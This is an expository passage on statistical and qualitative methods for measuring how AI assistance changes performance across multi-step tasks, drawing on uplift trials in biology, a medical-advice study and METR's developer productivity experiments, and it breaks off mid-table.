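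Good predictors may be hard to find. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience hardly predicted success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.72 to 1.43). Non-verbal reasoning did predict it (odds ratio 1.91 per standard deviation), but Hong and colleagues tested reasoning at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 participants took the test.

Statisticians disagree about whether the approach is useful. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who belongs to the relevant group, in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra, who had used the approach for the main analysis of a major HIV vaccine trial, defended it. According to *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events*, the group may be very small or may not exist, and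 identifying the effect requires assumptions that no real experiment could prove false.

The method leaves out people who get past the first step only because they have AI, and in research on misuse these may be the people of most concern. Without AI they never reach the second step, so there is nothing to compare their performance with.

### Modelling one transition at a time

Education researchers have long studied a procedure with many steps, namely school. In 1980 Mare introduced a model that treats each stage of education as a separate pass or fail and analyses it only among people who completed the stage before. Applied to an uplift trial, it would be

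log-odds of passing step *k*, among those who passed step *k* − 1 = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ × AI

where "log-odds" is the logarithm of the odds and "AI" is 1 for people with access and 0 for people without it. The number *a*ₖ reflects how hard the step is without AI, and *b*ₖ is the difference associated with access. Unlike the ordinal regression in the Active Site trial, which has one odds ratio for a whole task, this model gives each step its own. That makes it look ideal for finding where AI helps.

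In the radio example, the odds of passing tuning among those who reach it are 3 without AI and 1 with it. The model would therefore estimate an odds ratio of one third, even though the chatbot did nothing at that step. This is an accurate description, since more people reached tuning with AI and a smaller share of them passed. Researchers can read it as the effect of AI only if they assume that the people who reach tuning in each arm are alike in every unmeasured respect that affects how well they tune.

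Mare's own results illustrate the danger. According to *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions*, he found that the effects of some aspects of family background declined over six successive stages of schooling, beginning with finishing elementary school. This could be because family matters less as students get older, but selection could produce the same pattern. If children from poor families need unusual ability to reach university, those who do will be more able on average than their classmates from rich families, and this will hide part of the advantage that money still gives.

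In *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, Cameron and Heckman (1998) showed that the model implicitly assumes students decide on each stage without considering later ones. They also showed that the usual interpretation of its results depends on arbitrary assumptions about statistical distributions. Their alternative model, based on people's choices, explained the same data with fewer parameters.

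Both criticisms apply to uplift trials. Someone with a chatbot may start a difficult kit because they expect help with tuning later, so the later help can affect results at the first step. Researchers can add a term for unmeasured skill to their model, but pass rates alone don't show how that skill varies among participants. The fall from 75% to 50% could mean that weaker builders reached the tuning step or that the chatbot gave bad advice about tuning, and which explanation fits better may depend on the spread of skill the researchers assume.

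### How much of the effect passes through an earlier step

*Causal mediation analysis* splits the total effect of a treatment into the part that works through an intermediate result and the part that does not. In the radio trial, the first part is the extra radios that people finish because AI helped them solder. The second is any other effect of AI on whether people finish a radio, such as through better advice about tuning.

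Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define these parts by imagining what would happen to each person under different conditions. Let *T* be 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it. Let *M*(*t*) be a person's soldering result in arm *t*, and *Y*(*t*, *m*) their final result in arm *t* if their soldering result is *m*. For a person with AI, the effect that passes through soldering is

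*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))

The indirect effect of AI through soldering is *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0)). The person has AI in both terms, but in the second they have the soldering result they would have got without it. The direct effect is *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)), and the two add up to the total effect.

Nobody can observe the combination *Y*(1, *M*(0)), because a person with AI gets the soldering result they get with AI. To estimate its average, Imai and colleagues assume *sequential ignorability*, which has two parts:

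{*Y*(*t*′, *m*), *M*(*t*)} ⊥ *T* | *X*

*Y*(*t*′, *m*) ⊥ *M*(*t*) | *T* = *t*, *X*

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", the vertical bar means "among people with the same", and *X* stands for characteristics measured before the trial. Each of *t* and *t*′ can be either arm. The first line requires assignment to AI to be as good as random, which a randomised trial ensures. The second requires success at soldering to be as good as random too, among people in the same arm with the same measured characteristics. Imai and colleagues also require both soldering results to be possible for everyone.

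The radio example breaks the second condition because skill affects both steps. When the intermediate result is pass or fail, the estimated effect through that step for people with AI is the product of two differences. Access to AI raises the share who solder successfully by 40 percentage points. With AI, 50% of those who solder successfully finish a radio, compared with none of those who do not. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.5 gives an effect through soldering of 20 points. The total effect is 10 points, so the analysis would attribute a loss of 10 points to the chatbot's other effects, as if its advice about tuning had done harm.

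In fact, the whole 10-point gain comes from soldering. AI changed soldering results only for the less skilled 40%, a quarter of whom then finished a radio. Researchers could have found this by measuring skill beforehand and analysing the skill groups separately.

Measuring skill would not be enough if AI also changed the participants, as in the "onboarding" explanation of the cybersecurity results. If AI raises motivation, and motivation improves both soldering and tuning, the second condition fails. Recording motivation during the trial would not solve this problem without further assumptions, because the condition allows adjustment only for characteristics measured before treatment.

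Sequential ignorability cannot be tested directly, even in a randomised experiment. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which examines how much the estimate would change if an unmeasured characteristic affected both the intermediate and the final result. They apply it to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. The experimenters could randomise the report, but not the students' concern for public order, which was supposed to explain the report's effect on their tolerance of the rally. Students' politics might have influenced both their concern and their tolerance.

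### Giving everyone a finished step

Experimenters can give every participant a correctly soldered board before tuning begins, whereas they could not directly give participants an attitude. If everyone starts tuning with a good board, the difference between the arms is, on average, *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1). Statisticians call this a *controlled direct effect*, and it is close to what people usually mean by the effect of AI at one step. Researchers can estimate it with a segmented design without having to guess who would have passed the earlier step.

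Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer designs that divide a procedure into segments, for two reasons. First, segments show where in the procedure a failure occurred, which helps explain how AI changes performance. Second, they ensure that everyone attempts every part, even in the very hard tasks the researchers prefer, which almost nobody can finish without AI.

Suppose the organisers of the radio trial give a soldered board to everyone who fails at soldering, and 10% of the 20 weakest builders in each arm then tune successfully. In each arm, 30 skilled people, 10 less skilled people and two of the weakest pass the tuning step. The pass rate is 42% in both arms, which correctly shows that the chatbot does not affect tuning.

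The drawback is that people who receive a finished board no longer face the whole procedure. Multiplying the segments' pass rates also fails to give the overall success rate. Without AI, 40% of people solder successfully and 42% can tune a good board, which would suggest that about 17% finish. In fact, 30% finish, because people who are good at soldering also tend to be good at tuning. With AI, the same calculation gives 34%, while the actual rate is 40%.

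A board from the organisers may also not be equivalent to one the participant made. Imai and colleagues' definitions assume that a person's final result depends on the value of the intermediate result and not on how it came about. But a replacement board may be free of faults that would have caused trouble later. The participant who receives it also misses whatever they would have learned by making one, but sees an example of good work. Participants who know that a replacement is coming may not try as hard at soldering, which would spoil the measurement of the first step as well.

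Someone attempting a harmful project alone would get no replacements. A segmented trial could therefore find a large benefit at a last step that hardly anyone would reach in practice. I still expect that finding to be useful, because a later model might remove the earlier obstacle.

The Active Site trial was partly segmented. Its organisers supplied the materials for virus production, so people who had failed at molecular cloning could still attempt it. They also relaxed the first barrier, micropipetting. Few people met the initial standard, so the organisers added an easier one on the second day and let anyone who had still not met it by day ten move on. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that, because the tasks were separated, the results cannot show whether participants could have carried out a complete project.

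### Task order, small numbers and repeated tests

Participants in the Active Site trial could choose which of the available tasks to work on. Some tasks opened later than others; RNA quantification, for example, was available only from session 23 of 39. Virus production also required success at cell culture. Hong and colleagues write that they therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of AI on an individual task from the effects of difficulty, timing, prerequisites and who chose to attempt it.

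Fourteen people succeeded at virus production with AI and nine without it, but only those who had passed cell culture could try, and 53 people had passed with AI compared with 42 without it. Among those who qualified, the success rates were 26% and 21%. AI may have helped with virus production itself, or it may have helped more people pass cell culture, and pass it sooner, leaving them more time for virus production. Comparing everyone in each arm includes all these effects. Comparing only those who qualified has the same flaw as comparing only the radio builders who reached tuning.

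Estimates are also less precise when fewer people succeed. In cell culture, where 95 people succeeded, the success rate with AI was 1.25 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.62. In RNA quantification, where only 13 succeeded, the ratio was 1.58 with an interval from 0.57 to 4.43, so the larger ratio is much weaker evidence of a benefit. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test because it was unreliable with so few successes, and they looked for differences between types of participant only in cell culture.

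Testing many steps also raises the risk of a false alarm. If AI had no effect at any step, a single test at the usual 5% threshold would still give a false alarm one time in 20. The chance of at least one would be 19% with four independent tests and 68% with 22. Steps in a procedure are not independent, so the true chance would usually be lower, but still well above 5%.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Hong and colleagues chose not to adjust their results for individual tasks, arguing that each task measured a distinct laboratory skill and that adjusting would be too conservative. Their argument is reasonable for a reader who was interested in one particular task, such as cell culture, from the start, but less convincing for one who looks through all the tasks to find where AI helped, because the task that stands out may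 do so partly by luck.

For the four tasks after micropipetting, the corrected threshold would be 0.0125. The main results would not change, since none of the four reached even the usual threshold. But the cell culture result among people who attended regularly, with a P value of 0.025, would no longer be significant. The researchers had also expected AI to help least in cell culture when they planned the trial, which is another reason to wait for a second trial before treating cell culture as the task where AI helps most.

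Correcting for all 22 steps would lower the threshold to about 0.002, making real effects at the later steps even harder to detect. Hong and colleagues' combined model instead pulls the estimate for each task towards the average across all tasks, which tempers extreme results. The four versions of the model they tried gave broadly similar estimates of AI's average effect but different estimates of its effect on individual tasks.

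## Records of what people did with the AI

In the Active Site trial, ten of the 22 people who reached the molecular cloning milestone with AI did not complete the task. Pass rates cannot show whether the models' answers misled them, but the chat logs contain those answers. Such process data can locate a gain or loss within a single step, but researchers first have to turn hours of messages, video and notes into something they can count.

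### What each kind of record captures

Suppose a radio builder with a chatbot fits the wrong capacitor. The chat log shows whether the chatbot recommended that part. A screen recording also shows the forum page the builder opened before fitting it. If the organisers ask every half hour for the builder's best guess at the right part, the answers show when the builder switched from the right one to the wrong one. The builder's notes may give a reason, but they contain only what the builder thought worth writing down.

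In a trial, people in the comparison arm have no chat logs, so researchers can count how often people with AI asked for an explanation but have no matching count for people without it. Screen recordings, notes and interim answers can exist in both arms, so researchers can compare them.

### How researchers code the records

*Coding* means labelling each piece of a record with a category. Researchers can write the categories in advance or develop them while reading the material (inductive coding). In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial with software developers, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used inductive coding for the developers' notes. For the screen recordings, they gave labellers a prewritten list of activities, such as reading code, writing a prompt and waiting for the AI system to respond.

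The list came with rules for borderline cases. When a developer alternated between reading and writing code, the labeller chose "writing" if it took up more than half the time. Tidying AI-generated code had its own label. These choices affect the results. If labellers had counted tidying as ordinary writing, AI would have appeared to save less writing time.

Two people can apply the same rules differently, so researchers often have them code the same material separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels on which they agree, but it is misleading when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 messages from radio builders and each marks ten as correcting an error. They agree on only five of those, but they also agree that 85 messages contain no correction, so their overall agreement is 90%. Two people who each marked ten messages at random would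 agree 82% of the time. A common statistic called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Coders who agree may still both be wrong, so researchers can also compare their labels with a trusted reference. Becker and colleagues told labellers that the researchers would check one submission in ten against labels of their own and pay a $250 bonus for accurate timing. They do not report how accurate the labels were.

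Language models can now label records, which makes it practical to label thousands of them. They can also estimate quantities. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex software. Using several models reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

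Researchers can test a model's labels against a sample that people coded by hand. *Precision* is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the model finds. A model that labels cautiously can have high precision and low recall, while one that labels almost everything as an error correction will have high recall and low precision.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

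Zhang, Knight and colleagues collected nearly all of these records for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. They also kept notes and wrote a reflection after each task, and the platform logged most of their queries to the AI systems.

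Forty-seven participants with a scientific or technical background were randomly assigned to attempt coding tasks with or without AI. The other ten answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, but unlike randomisation, it does not ensure that the questions in the two conditions are equally difficult on average.

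Novices' adjusted accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI (just over 17%) as without it (about 5%). The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the rise in accuracy.

The interim answers give some idea of when AI helped. On most task sets, scores with AI kept improving as people worked, while scores without it barely changed. A single early suggestion from a chatbot would not produce that pattern. But participants could stop when they felt they were making no progress, so the later averages may overrepresent people who still had ideas to try.

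People with AI were also more confident at every checkpoint. Both groups were overconfident, though people with AI were somewhat less so. Participants who said they were 100% confident scored about 45% on average with AI and 35% without it.

#### The task with the key paper supplied

The exception was a task set called Long-Form Virology, where people with AI averaged 0.53 and people without it averaged 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant. The organisers had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped, and left participants to interpret the paper.

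This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the paper to some people and not others. Only about 15 people attempted the task, so chance could also have hidden a benefit. The organisers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, but this affected both groups, so it does not obviously explain why AI gave no advantage.

Although the averages were similar, the AI group did better on one of the task's six parts, worse on three, and equally well on another. Having the paper could explain why AI gave no advantage, but not why people with AI did worse on some parts. Their scores fell slightly over time, which is consistent with AI having led some of them away from good answers, but this is weak evidence because there were so few participants.

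#### Why error correction may not be the cause

After each task, participants who had AI chose the form of assistance they found most useful. The most common choices were explaining concepts (35%) and finding information (25%). Only 12% chose detecting errors.

The researchers also used language models, text-matching rules and other software to measure 28 features of what participants wrote. The language models followed a codebook that defined each behaviour and listed examples and cases to exclude. In the radio project, replacing an incorrect component would count as correcting a major error, while fixing a misspelt part name would count as correcting a minor one. The table gives the estimated change in how often some behaviours appeared when people had AI.

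| Behaviour in the response | Change with AI, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing frustration | +38.6 | 10.0 to 64.6 |
| Correcting a major error | +37.2 | 5.6 to 66.5 |
| Explaining a biological mechanism | +20.6 | 3.1 to 35.9 |
| Planning next steps | +17.8 | 7.0 to 30.0 |
| Listing resources | +16.1 | 0.8 to 31.7 |
| Explaining one's own reasoning | +2.4 | −12.7 to 17.4 |

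Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may explain the gain in accuracy better than explanation or information gathering does. AI access raised both error correction and accuracy, but their results don't show that the corrections caused the gain. For example, a chatbot might teach radio builders to read the diagram, which gets more radios working, and also prompt them to mention their mistakes more often. Error correction and success would then rise together even if the corrections made no difference.

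More corrections can also mean there were more errors to correct. If a chatbot recommends the wrong capacitor and then changes its recommendation, the builder has corrected a major error but is no better off than someone who chose the right part to begin with.

The measure of explanation that did not rise counted participants explaining their *own* reasoning, so it does not show whether explanations from the AI systems helped. This weakens the comparison with explanation. Explanations of biological mechanisms did become more common with AI, and about 77% of the AI group's records include a mention of asking a model for an explanation.

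The reflection questions may also have influenced the codes. The organisers asked the AI group to describe times when a model had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", and asked the group without AI about the obstacles they had faced. Asking only the AI group to recall frustrating moments could account for part of the rise in frustration, and perhaps in error correction.

The size of the rise in error correction is also uncertain. The estimate is 37 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 66, and the raw shares differ by only 6.6 points. The code appears at least once in 16.9% of the AI group's records and 10.3% of the comparison group's. The paper presents these as shares of its 57 participants, but they match 13 out of 77 and 7 out of 68, so the unit was probably not a person. The paper warns against using the raw shares to compare the groups, but they are still a reason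 not to treat 37 points as precise.

The language models coded the responses without being told who had used AI, but this concealment was only partial because many participants with AI named the models they had used. The researchers cite earlier work supporting the use of language models for such analysis, but report no comparison of their own labels with human ones. One result suggests that this check would have been worthwhile: the measure of refusals by an AI system was positive for 22.1% of the comparison group's records, although that group had no AI system. Unless many of its members cheated by using AI, the measure must have been picking up something other than refusals.

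A missing code may also mean only that a participant didn't mention something. Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication in what they wrote that they had difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The paper's abstract describes them as reporting little difficulty, but some may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

### Members of the public with medical questions

A second study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), traces information from the AI system to the user's final answer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or any other source they would normally use at home. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the data are from August to October 2024, and the models are now old.

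Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. They decided what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their decision. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each situation, and a separate group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses in each arm, and each person gave at most two.

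They also gave the full situations directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where correct answers were lost.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full situation | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

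On average, the rate of naming a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points from the model working alone to its conversations with people, and by at least another 34 points from those conversations to people's final answers. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used other sources, mostly search engines and health websites, as for people who used AI. If a third of AI users named one, about 47% of people using other sources would have done so.

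#### What users told the models

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and medical situation. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One user whose situation involved gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

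The problem appeared in 16 of the 30 conversations, which is enough to show that it was common but not to measure it precisely, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The models also made mistakes of their own, such as focusing on a minor detail in the user's message or adding wrong suggestions to an answer that had been right.

It can be hard to tell from a transcript whether the user or the model was at fault. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, an important warning sign. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, though the difference in advice may reflect the missing detail. The model should arguably have asked the first person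 about it.

#### What users did with the suggestions

The second loss happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 38.7% of them correct. Users therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

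Part of this loss follows from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a longer list was more likely to be correct. If a model suggests two conditions and only one is relevant, a user who picks one at random will be right half the time, and the researchers observed a loss of about half. A doctor might consider the conversation helpful because it contained the right condition, but it did not give the user a good way to tell which condition was right.

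For the level of care, by contrast, much of the problem lay with the models, which chose the right level only 56.3% of the time even when they had the full details of the situation. Users with AI were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from people without it.

Software did most of the coding. GPT-4o extracted the conditions mentioned in each conversation, and a text-matching program compared them with the doctors' list, allowing for misspellings. On 200 cases the researchers had scored by hand, the matching program had precision and recall of 95.8%, with two false positives and two false negatives. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same 200 cases to tune the program. They also measure only the matching, not GPT-4o's extraction. If GPT-4o missed a correct condition in a conversation, the correct answer would seem to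 have disappeared earlier than it did.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the human users with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well in different situations than people did. Simulated conversations are easy to produce, but relying on them in this study would have hidden most of the loss.

Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so the percentages probably do not describe current systems. Comparing the stages is still useful because each loss needs a different improvement. Better questions from the model could reduce the first loss, and reducing the second might require the model to explain which condition fits best and why.

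### Software developers who felt faster

The METR trial compared the measured effect of AI assistance with what people believed the effect was. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI, so every developer worked both ways. Between February and June 2025, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on tasks that allowed AI.

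| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. Developers recorded their own working times, but the screen recordings gave a similar result. Among tasks with both measures, AI increased the time by 24% according to the developers' records and 25% according to the length of the recordings. The developers therefore seem to have timed individual tasks well enough but misjudged how AI affected those times.

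#### What the recordings showed

Labellers worked through 143 hours of video, marking changes in activity to within about ten seconds and sorting them into 27 categories. The researchers then removed recordings with problems such as missing footage, a large mismatch with the reported time, or forbidden use of AI. That left 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and they were idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%.

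For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares amount to about 11 minutes of reviewing and five of waiting. These 16 minutes do not necessarily account for most of the added time. AI also saved some time on writing and searching, so other activities must have added more than 19 minutes. The recordings show how developers divided their time, but not which minutes they could have avoided. Whether reviewing was worthwhile may depend on whether they kept the code.

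The labelled recordings were not a random sample of the work, because labellers began with the shorter ones and developers often did not record small changes they made after a colleague's review. The recordings were still useful for checking whether developers followed the rules on AI use. Developers used AI in three of the 54 labelled recordings where it was forbidden, and did not use it in 16.4% of those where it was allowed.

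Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and the models' lack of knowledge about the code that nobody had written down. They call this evidence speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

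At first, only one developer was thought to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. Adding that person's tasks would bring the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

#### The follow-up and newer evidence

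The slowdown does not apply to current tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% among the returning developers and 4% among the new ones. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

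METR's researchers think these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Randomisation cannot correct for the withheld tasks because they never entered the experiment.

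The records also became harder to interpret. Developers had begun to use AI agents, which can work for long periods without supervision. They often did something unrelated while they waited, and some ran several agents at once. An hour of a developer's time no longer corresponded to an hour of work on one task, which made the reported times unreliable.

Becker and colleagues nevertheless think AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. Later evidence also suggests this but does not establish how large the gain is. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed and an increase of between 1.4 and 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured.

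Records from companies avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Readers cannot always examine such evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

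Large sets of work records can show which step limits the gain from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies and compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the amount of finished software did not rise as much. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

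Companies chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. But it covers code review, which a study of individual programmers could easily miss. AI can help programmers write code faster and still leave their team waiting for reviews.

### What the records leave out

Records of behaviour contain little direct evidence of thought. METR's labellers could mark a developer as "thinking" when nothing was happening on the screen, but they had to guess from the surrounding activity. In the medical conversations, one participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it later. A coder who saw only the first message would have recorded a failure to describe the symptoms. Two others appear to have trusted a model partly because it seemed confident or human, which the researchers learned only by asking them to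 justify their choices. People's explanations of their own behaviour can also be wrong, as the developers' estimates of their speed were.

Work done by hand may leave no digital trace. A radio builder can get correct soldering instructions from a chatbot and still overheat the joint, and the chat log would look the same as a successful builder's. Video of the workbench might show how long the iron touched the joint, but not how the joint felt to an experienced builder. This gap is serious in laboratory studies, where a good plan may fail because of a movement nobody recorded.

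Even a complete record would not show which behaviours caused success. Zhang and colleagues observed that novices who deferred more to the AI systems tended to perform better. Deferring may have helped, since the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. But people may also defer more when a model's answer is clear and convincing, and models may give such answers more often on questions they get right. Participants decided how much to defer, just as people in the Active Site trial decided how much to use AI.

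## Cognitive task analysis: finding the decisions inside each step

Researchers can question skilled people using cognitive task analysis to learn what chat logs leave out. For example, a log can show that a chatbot told a radio builder to heat the joint until the solder flows, but not how an experienced builder recognises that moment or what a beginner looks at instead. In an uplift study, the analysis could show what a person has to get right within each step, and therefore what help an AI system would have to give.

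### Actions and decisions

*Hierarchical task analysis*, an older approach, lists what people do. An analyst divides a goal into subtasks and keeps dividing until only simple actions remain. Soldering a radio board, for example, divides into heating the joint, applying solder and removing the iron. *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy* is a plan to apply the method to video of ten keyhole operations to remove the appendix. Analysts would agree on the best techniques and acceptable variations, then count anything else as an error, even though not every departure harms the patient.

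A list of steps works well when an observer can see everything that matters. According to *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, cognitive task analysis developed as researchers turned to more complex tasks, where much of the work is making decisions that nobody can observe directly. The two approaches are compatible, since an analyst needs a list of steps before asking what makes each one hard.

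*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) lists both the actions and the decisions in a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel. The 26 actions include guiding the camera around each bend. The decisions include how hard the doctor can push without causing harm, whether the bowel is clean enough and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. Two doctors could look identical on video as they push the camera around the same bend, even if one judged the resistance correctly and the other was lucky.

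### Going back over a difficult case

The best-known form of cognitive task analysis is the critical decision method. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a short history by the psychologist Gary Klein, he and two colleagues developed it in 1988 in a study he led of fireground commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as an extension of a 1954 technique for collecting accounts of important incidents. The method added questions about expertise, such as which cues people relied on and what made a situation seem typical.

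The interviewer takes an expert through one remembered incident several times. Suppose the expert repairs radios.

1. The expert chooses a difficult case and tells the story without interruption. The repairer remembers a radio that worked when cold but went silent after ten minutes.
2. The interviewer puts the events on a timeline, and the expert corrects it and fills in gaps. The repairer now remembers tapping the case before opening it.
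3. They go through the timeline again, and the interviewer asks what information the expert used at each decision and how the case compared with others. The repairer explains that the tap briefly brought the sound back, which suggested a cracked joint and not a dead component.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a beginner would have done at that point. The repairer thinks a beginner would have started replacing parts.

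The interviewee left the tap out of the first telling and explained its meaning only when the interviewer asked about it. The choice of incident also affects what interviews can reveal. For *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*, researchers asked ten people with at least ten years' experience to choose a challenging incident that had involved other organisations. Their accounts of Ebola outbreaks and a cyclone could reveal a lot about coordination under pressure but less about routine work.

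*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a shorter version based on the expert's most recent case. Some of its questions are about when the person consulted written guidance, how they knew whether to trust it, and whether they had to modify it. These questions apply equally well to a chatbot's advice.

Hoffman also describes a weather forecaster who looked at the buildings downtown to predict when fog would lift. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. No official procedure contained this rule, and Hoffman doubts that one ever would.

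### Three shorter interviews

Full analyses take time and training. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) developed a quicker, three-interview method for people who design US Navy courses.

In the *task diagram*, the expert divides the task into three to six parts and identifies those that require the most thought. The limit keeps the interview from becoming too detailed.

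In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer asks an expert for real examples of different kinds of expertise, such as noticing something unusual, improvising or realising that equipment is giving a misleading reading. For each example, the expert describes the cues and strategies involved and explains why a novice would find the situation hard.

In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a challenging scenario and lists its main events and decisions. For each one, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, which cues led them to think so and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make. Militello and colleagues found that a written description was enough if the situation was difficult, and that the scenario did not need to be realistic.

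The analyst then combines the answers in a table. The one below condenses an example about car tyres from Militello and colleagues' training workshops.

| Difficult part | Why novices struggle | What experienced people do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing uneven wear | They don't know how a tyre should look, and they miss a slight shake | Glance at the tyres regularly, and notice when the steering wheel shakes or pulls to one side |
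| Checking the tyre by hand | Dirt and rough tread feel much like a real fault | Spin the tyre and watch for a wobble, then feel the sidewall for ridges |
| Finding the cause | They don't connect the pattern of wear with the mechanical problem | Imagine the tyre rolling along the road, and ask what would make it wear that way |

A list of actions might reduce all of this to "inspect the tyres". Militello and colleagues suspect that their shorter interviews produce more superficial information than the critical decision method does, but they had no good way to measure the loss.

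### How much experts leave out

Analysts use cognitive task analysis because experts describe their own work incompletely. In the colonoscopy study, Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching the procedure to junior doctors. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then compared what the surgeons said with the lists of actions and decisions.

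| Surgeon | Said what to do | Explained how to do it | Described the decision |
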